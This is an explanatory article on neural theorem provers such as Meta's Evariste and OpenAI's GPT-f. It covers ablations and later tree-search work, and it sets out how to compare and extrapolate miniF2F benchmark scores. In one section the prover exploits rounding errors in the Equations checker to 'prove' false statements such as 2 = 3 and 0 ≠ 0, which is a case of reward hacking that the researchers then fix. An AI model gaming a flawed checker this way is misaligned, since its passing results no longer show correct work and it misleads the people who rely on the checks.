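The supervised model, which was not trained on its own searches, was within 1.3 points of OpenAI's best test score. One day of online training added 3.6 points and put Evariste ahead of OpenAI with about a ninth of the GPU compute. Six more days added only 1.7 points, or about four problems. The compute figures exclude Meta's heavy CPU use. Each prover ran Lean on 48 CPU cores.

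The 58.6% was measured differently from the other scores in its column. The final model trained on the statements of the miniF2F-valid problems, without proofs, and the score counts every problem it proved at least once during training. Lample and colleagues call this the transductive setup. It is a fair test of how many proofs a system can find when it is allowed to learn from its failures on the problems it has to solve, and Lean checks the proofs in either setup. But it does not measure performance on new problems. The seven-day model had not trained on these statements, and its 47.5% is practically the same as OpenAI's 47.3%.

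On the test half, which none of these models trained on, the final model beat the seven-day model by 0.4 percentage points, or one problem. Training on the validation statements therefore improved performance on unseen problems very little.

The same caution applies to miniF2F-curriculum, where Evariste proved 139 of the 327 problems in seven days, compared with 100 for OpenAI's model. Evariste tried each statement about 250 times on the first day alone, while OpenAI made 64 attempts per statement over its eight rounds.

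Some of Evariste's proofs are longer than the one-line olympiad proof OpenAI had reported. One proves the second part of a 1964 IMO problem, that 7 never divides 2ⁿ + 1. It takes about twenty tactics and uses strong induction, in which a case may depend on any earlier case, along with the fact that 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺³ leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

### What produced the gain

Because Lean needs so much processor time, Lample and colleagues ran most of their ablations (experiments that remove or change one component) in Metamath and in their own environment, Equations. In Equations, the prover has to prove identities such as sin(2*x*) = 2 sin(*x*) cos(*x*) from about 200 elementary rules. The Metamath scores below are pass@8. The Equations scores are cumulative and cover 160 identities for which the model had no proofs.

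| Version | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No online training | 61.0% | 55.8% | at most 36% |
| Evariste | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| Without the critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Critic target 0 for every unsolved goal | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| Same search settings every time | 69.8% | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| Training on all proofs found, not only minimal ones | 57.4% | 54.8% | 40.6% |

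The choice of training proofs mattered most. When the model trained on every proof it found, it did worse in Metamath than without online training. Using a critic added 5.2 points on the Metamath test theorems and 12.5 in Equations. In Equations, a critic that treated all unsolved goals as failures gave worse results than having no critic.

Evariste's gains were much larger on statements included in its training. These smaller runs raised the score by 7.6 points on the Metamath validation theorems, which were part of the online training, but by only 1.6 points on the test theorems. A larger run did better on both, proving 82.6% of the validation theorems at least once and raising pass@32 on the test theorems from 61.2% to 72.4%.

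Frequent updates also helped. In Equations, provers that loaded a new model every five minutes proved more identities in the same time than those that updated every hour or every six hours. To rule out the number of attempts as the explanation, Lample and colleagues also tested a model that was never updated, giving it as many attempts as Evariste. In Metamath, this model levelled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while Evariste passed 74% and was still improving after seven days.

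Computer-generated theorems raised Meta's score in Lean. Meta produced them by applying rules at random in Equations and translating the results into Lean. Without them, the final model scored 38.5% on miniF2F-test instead of 41.0%. The 2.5-point difference is more than half of the model's 4.4-point lead over OpenAI.

The paper does not compare HTPS with best-first search using the same model, so it cannot show how much the new search contributed. Its best evidence is that the supervised Metamath model, using HTPS, proved 61.2% of test theorems, compared with 56.2% for GPT-f after expert iteration. But the two systems also differed in pre-training, network design and search budget, and were tested on different selections of theorems.

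### How the model proved that 2 = 3

Equations was convenient for experiments, but it had no small trusted core like Lean's. Early versions checked expressions without variables by computing them approximately, and the model learned to exploit the rounding errors. It eventually found proofs that Equations accepted for every statement it was given, including false ones such as 2 = 3.

That proof uses the rule that two numbers are equal if their exponentials are equal. Applying the rule twice changes the goal from 2 = 3 to *e*^(*e*²) = *e*^(*e*³). The model then put a minus sign on both sides and applied the rule once more, which left

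*e*^(−*e*^(*e*²)) = *e*^(−*e*^(*e*³))

The left side is roughly 10⁻⁷⁰³ and the right side is far smaller. Both are too small for the computer's standard number format, so it rounded them to zero and accepted the equation.

In another false proof, the model derived 0 ≠ 0. The cosine of π/2 is exactly zero, but the software computed it as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. It ignored differences that small when checking equations, but it also had a rule that a number is nonzero if its square root is nonzero. Taking the square root three times turns 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ into about 0.009, which was large enough to count as nonzero. The model could then conclude that cos(π/2) ≠ 0, and so that 0 ≠ 0, which let it prove any two expressions equal.

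Training had rewarded whatever the checker accepted, so the flaw was in the checker. Lample and colleagues fixed it by allowing numerical checks only for rational numbers, which a computer can evaluate exactly. After the fix, their largest run still proved 91.3% of the identities. Its first proof that sin(2π + *x*) = sin(*x*) had 353 steps, and it later found one with 69.

In Lean, Meta's researchers ran the trusted core after every tactic, because tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs. This catches incorrect proofs but not mistakes in the formal statements. One of the IMO proofs they present, of a 2001 problem, is valid only because the formal statement contains a mistake.

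### Later evidence on tree search

Later work has tested whether provers need this kind of search. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) returned to best-first search without a critic. Its only change to GPT-f's score was to divide the sum of log-probabilities by a power of the path's length, which penalizes long paths less. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% on miniF2F-test, compared with 65.9% and 68.4% for two best-first provers with critics and 63.5% for a prover with MCTS. The systems had different models and training data, and BFS-Prover used about twelve times as many model calls as the MCTS prover, so the result shows that simple search can compete, but not that it is better.

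REAP offers a more controlled test of the critic. Wang and colleagues built an MCTS prover with 1.7 billion parameters that solves 195 of the 244 test problems, or 79.9%, at pass@32. When they set all value estimates to zero, it still solved 193, with slightly longer proofs on average. Allowing 8,192 search steps instead of 512 added only seven problems. Training had a much larger effect, raising the score from 62.3% to 79.9%. The tool that suggests relevant library theorems also had a large effect, and the prover solved 30 fewer problems when a rule-based tool called MePo replaced it. With a well-trained policy and 32 attempts, the critic adds little on miniF2F. It may have mattered more in training, since Wang and colleagues removed it only at test time.

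Many newer provers write a whole proof and use Lean's error messages to revise it, instead of searching tactic by tactic. In a comparison by Xin and colleagues, whole-proof systems scored between 87.7% and 99.6% on miniF2F-test. Xin and colleagues' own best-first prover scored 86.1% alone and 95% with a planning model. Working step by step can still give much shorter proofs, because the model receives the result of each tactic. For one AIME problem, their prover needed a single call to `simp`, while a whole-proof model wrote more than 2,000 lines.

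*LeanTree* (2025) reports a small test of this explanation with a single model. The model performed worse when it wrote one tactic at a time without seeing the current goals than when it wrote the whole proof at once. Showing it the goals improved its performance.

By 2026 whole-proof systems led PutnamBench, a harder benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) added features one by one to Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose language model, and tested it on 100 of these problems. Letting the model revise its proof after each failure helped most, more than giving it notes on earlier attempts or a way to search the library.

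Tree search has remained useful as part of larger systems. DeepMind's AlphaProof combines it with reinforcement learning. AlphaProof and a geometry solver together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, which Nature Asia (2025) describes as equivalent to a silver medal. The Harmonic Team's Aristotle solved five of six in 2025, a gold-medal result. Aristotle drafts a proof in ordinary language, divides it into lemmas, then searches for a formal proof of each. The team also retrained Aristotle on its own attempts at a problem before trying again, much as Meta had trained Evariste on the validation statements.

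HTPS's central idea, that a goal needs one successful approach and an approach needs all its subgoals proved, also works with steps much larger than a tactic. In *LEVER*, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose ways to divide a theorem into lemmas, then search for the combination that looks cheapest to finish. They compared this with an agent that used the same language model but worked on the proof in one long conversation, with a limit of $3 per problem for both. On 80 PutnamBench problems, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the single-conversation agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. They had chosen problems that were moderately expensive for that agent, so the gap may be smaller on other problems. They attribute the saving to shorter contexts, since LEVER works on each lemma without rereading everything it has tried elsewhere in the proof.

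## How to compare the scores and place them on a trend line

The best Lean test scores of 2021 and 2022 were 29.2%, 36.6% and 41.0%, but the provers had different numbers of attempts and very different search budgets. Anyone placing these scores on a trend line first needs to check what each one measures.

### Match the half and the number of attempts

For every score, note which half of miniF2F it covers and how many attempts the prover had at each problem. Without these details, "41%" could mean any of three results:

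| Model | Half | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model after eight rounds on the full set | validation | 8 | 41.2% |
| OpenAI's bootstrapped model | validation | 64 | 41.2% |
| Meta's final model | test | 64 | 41.0% |

On the test half of miniF2F with 64 attempts, the score rose from OpenAI's 36.6% in February 2022 to Meta's 41.0% in May. OpenAI's 41.2% was measured under different conditions, so plotting it next to Meta's score would hide this improvement. The increase from 31% to 42% in the abstract of Lample and colleagues' paper is also easy to misread, because it refers to miniF2F-curriculum, whose problems Meta's prover had practiced on.

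The test scores are the ones to plot, since Meta trained its final model on the validation statements. But the 29.2% score was measured with 8 attempts per statement, and the other two with 64. With 8 attempts, the best score rose by 5.3 points between August 2021 and February 2022, from 29.2% to 34.5%. With 64 attempts, it rose by another 4.4 points by May, from 36.6% to 41.0%. Adding the two gives a gain of 9.7 points, compared with 11.8 if the difference in attempts is ignored.

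Another option is to estimate what the 2021 model would have scored with 64 attempts. Going from 8 to 64 attempts added 2.1 to 2.5 points to the test scores of OpenAI's three 2022 models, so about 31.5% is a reasonable guess.

### Compare the search effort

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, because an attempt can be one call to a model or a search with thousands of calls. When Quinn (2024), in *chart minif2f progress over time*, asked the Lean forum for a chart of miniF2F scores, Jason Rute replied that grouping them by pass@*k* is misleading. One tree search that calls GPT-4 at every node takes about as much compute as 100 whole proofs written by GPT-4, while 100 tree searches with a small network take far less than either. Rute preferred an approximate count of model calls.

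For the early provers, a similar measure is the largest number of tactics the model could generate for one problem. This is the number of attempts multiplied by the expansions per attempt and the tactics per expansion.

| Prover | Calculation | Maximum tactics per problem | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with PACT, 2021 | 8 × 128 × 16 | about 16,000 | 29.2% |
| OpenAI, 2022 | 64 × 512 × 8 | about 262,000 | 36.6% |
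| Meta, 2022 | 64 × 5,000 × 26 | about 8.3 million | 41.0% |

The figure of 26 tactics per expansion is an average. Meta's prover chose 8, 16, 32 or 48 at random for each search, so the total could range from 2.6 to 15.4 million tactics. All of these figures are upper bounds, because a search stops when it finds a proof or runs out of goals. Meta's figure probably overstates the actual effort the most, because its cap of 5,000 expansions was so high.

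The maximum search budget grew 16-fold, then about 32-fold from OpenAI's models to Meta's. For OpenAI's models, each doubling of attempts between 8 and 64 added 0.7 or 0.8 points on the test half. At that rate, the five doublings from OpenAI's budget to Meta's would add about 3.5 to 4 points, which is most of Meta's 4.4-point lead. But Meta mainly ran longer searches rather than more of them, so the real effect may have been different.

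This is only a rough estimate, but it means that the rise from 36.6% to 41.0% is weak evidence that Meta's method was better than OpenAI's. Online training still improved Meta's own results by 5.7 points, since its supervised model scored 35.3% with the same 64 attempts.

Counting tactics works for these three provers because their networks were similar in size, with 600 to 774 million parameters. Later provers can be hundreds of times larger and may write a whole proof in one call, so total computing power is a better measure for them, though few papers report it.

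### Allow for statistical error

Each of the 244 problems is worth 0.41 percentage points. Meta's 41.0% corresponds to 100 solved problems. OpenAI's 36.6% does not correspond to a whole number of problems, probably because Polu and colleagues ran extra attempts and averaged the results to reduce noise.

Averaging reduces the random variation from the search, but not from the choice of benchmark problems. If the 244 problems are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/244). For a score of 41%, this is 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±6 points.

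The whole rise from 29.2% to 41.0% is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Meta's lead over OpenAI is only about as large as its standard error. These calculations treat the scores as coming from separate sets of problems, but all the provers took the same test, so comparing two provers on the problems that only one of them proved can be more precise. If Meta's prover had proved 20 problems that OpenAI's missed, and missed 9 that OpenAI's proved, the difference of 11 would be about two standard errors (11/√29). The actual counts can't be worked out from the overall scores.

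### Check what was proved

The formal statement proved in Lean can be easier than the contest problem it came from, most often because it includes the answer. In one AIME problem from 1990, students must use four equations to find the value of *ax*⁵ + *by*⁵. In the Lean version, the prover must show that the value is 20. Zheng and colleagues included the answer in the same way for multiple-choice questions and for problems where students must find all solutions. They warned that this sometimes makes a problem much easier, which could make it hard to compare provers with people fairly.

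The 1961 IMO problem that OpenAI's model proved was simplified even more. In the original, students must solve three equations in *x*, *y* and *z* that involve constants *a* and *b*, and find the conditions on *a* and *b* that make the solutions distinct and positive. The Lean version leaves out solving the equations and supplies the conditions, so the prover only has to show that they follow.

Other statements contain mistakes. The 2001 IMO problem that Meta's model proved concerns whole numbers *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > 0 for which

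*ac* + *bd* = (*b* + *d* + *a* − *c*)(*b* + *d* − *a* + *c*)

The task is to show that *ab* + *cd* is not prime. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, where a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. The numbers 65, 50, 34 and 11 satisfy the original equation, since both sides equal 2,760. But Lean computes 50 + 11 − 65 as 0 before adding 34, so the last factor becomes 34 instead of 30 and the equation fails.

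The same happens to every solution. If *a* is at least *b* + *d*, Lean's equation simplifies to (*b* − *c*)(*d* − *c*) = 0, which is impossible because *b* > *c* > *d*. If *a* is smaller than *b* + *d*, Lean subtracts correctly, but the original equation has no solutions in that case. So no numbers satisfy the formal hypotheses, and any conclusion follows from them. Lample and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

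OpenAI's paper contains a similar case from miniF2F-curriculum, `mathd_train_algebra_217`. The original problem defines two functions, *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* and *g*(*x*) = *bx* + *a*, with *a* ≠ *b*, but the statement printed in the paper assigns both formulas to *f*. Setting *x* = 0 then gives *f*(0) = *b* and *f*(0) = *a*, which contradicts *a* ≠ *b*. Polu and colleagues present the proof as an example of the model chaining several non-trivial steps, including the choice of a suitable number, which was 0. The problem was used only in training, so it does not directly affect the test score.

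Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems in the Lean 4 version and corrected more than 300 formal statements. They found:

- 16 statements that could not be proved, 13 of them in the test half
- 88 simplified statements, 40 of them in the test half
- 81 "excessively simplified" statements, 45 of them in the test half

About a third of the miniF2F test statements were easier than they should have been. The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, has two versions. One still supplies the answers, and the other requires the prover to find the answer or pick it from the choices, as in the original competitions.

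Ospanov and colleagues ran five newer provers on both versions, with 32 attempts per problem. On the version with answers, test scores fell by 5 to 10 points. The best prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, dropped from 82.0% to 74.2%, even though it could now prove 8 of the 13 repaired problems. On the competition version, scores fell by another 2 to 4 points. The ranking of the five provers stayed the same.

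In a harder test, a second model first had to translate each problem from English into Lean, and a proof counted only if the statement it proved matched the English version. With the best translator, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 49.2% of the original test half.

For the 2021–2022 series, these errors affect the level of the scores more than the trend, because the three provers worked from largely the same statements. They also limit the maximum score, which would be 94.7% with 13 unprovable statements. Some of these errors may have appeared only when the benchmark moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4, so the limit for the early provers could be different.

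### Plot the Isabelle results separately

Three methods from 2022 have scores on the test half of the Isabelle version, which are close to the Lean scores:

| Method | Date | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Thor | May 2022 | 29.9% |
| Thor, retrained with autoformalization | May 2022 | 35.2% |
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | October 2022 | 39.3% |

Thor combines a language model with external automated provers (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). In autoformalization, a computer translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements, which the second method used as training problems for Thor. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes Draft, Sketch, and Prove as drafting a proof in ordinary language, turning it into a formal outline, and filling in the details. People wrote the informal proofs used for the 39.3% score. The best score with informal proofs written by a language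 model was 38.9%.

The Isabelle results need their own trend line because Isabelle offers different automation from Lean. Its tool Sledgehammer picks relevant facts from the library, sends the problem to external provers, and tries to rebuild their proof in Isabelle. Together with a few standard tactics, Sledgehammer proved 20.9% of the test problems without a language model. The Isabelle statements and library are also different, so the same problem may be easier in one system than in the other. A combined chart would show a drop from the Lean record of 41.0% in May 2022 to the Isabelle result of 39.3% in October, even though scores were rising in both systems.

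### Extend the line

Zheng and colleagues published their score of 29.2% at the end of August 2021, and Lample and colleagues published theirs of 41.0% in late May 2022, about 0.73 years later. A straight line through the two scores rises by 16.3 percentage points a year and reaches 100% around January 2026.

A logistic curve is a better model for a percentage than a straight line, which continues past 100% and doesn't account for the last problems usually being the hardest. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rises at a constant rate. Here the log-odds rise from −0.89 to −0.36, or 0.72 a year. At that rate, the score reaches 90% around the end of 2025 but doesn't reach 99% until 2029.

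The table compares both forecasts with scores that Lean provers later achieved.

| Date | Straight line | Logistic curve | Actual score | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 74% | 75% | 46.3% | DeepSeek-Prover, 64 attempts |
| August 2024 | 77% | 78% | 63.5% | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 |
| February 2025 | 85% | 83% | 72.95% | BFS-Prover, best result |
| July 2025 | 93% | 87% | 99.6% | Seed-Prover |

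For two years, progress was much slower than either forecast, and then it overtook both. In 2024, Harmonic announced a much higher score for Aristotle, but only in a blog post. Rute thought the score sounded too good to be true and guessed that the system used a lot of computing power.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover missed only one of the 244 problems. It must have used a corrected version of the benchmark, since 13 statements in the uncorrected version were unprovable. Its score is still the highest that Kripner and Straka list in October 2026, and they call miniF2F saturated. Davis gives 99.2% for another system, Hilbert, which breaks theorems into smaller ones and looks up useful results for each.

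The straight line's date for 100% was only about half a year too late, but this was partly luck. The forecast depends heavily on the first point: replacing 29.2% with the estimated 31.5% for 64 attempts moves the date from January 2026 to late 2026, and moves the logistic curve's date for 99% from 2029 to 2031. Statistical error matters even more. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 95% range for the gain would be about 3 to 20 points, which would put the date anywhere from 2024 to 2035. The provers that scored above the line also relied on much larger language models, so they did not simply continue the trend of 2021 and 2022.

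Different search budgets still complicate comparisons between the highest scores. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.03% with 2,048 attempts and compares this with 92.2% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 8,192 attempts, a difference of two problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 had scored 88.1% with 32 attempts, so 256 times as many attempts added about four percentage points.

Once scores are this close to 100%, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score is more informative. Kripner and Straka estimate that their prover used about 90 times less computing power than Meta's and scored 50.8%, compared with 41.0% for Meta's. The two papers are 53 months apart, which implies that the computing power required halved about every eight months. The comparison is imperfect because the newer prover worked from corrected Lean 4 statements.

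### What people expected at the time

Lample and colleagues wrote in 2022 that proving all of miniF2F "remains elusive". They expected that searching for proofs of existing theorems would not supply enough training data in the long run, and that generating new theorems automatically would be a future milestone. Later provers did train on far more problems produced by computers, although many were translations of existing problems.

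The miniF2F trend could not by itself predict when AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. Only 20 of the 244 test problems come from the IMO, so a prover could score 91.8% without solving any of them. In February 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold by 2025, which were below 8% for Christiano and above 16% for Yudkowsky. Two AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.
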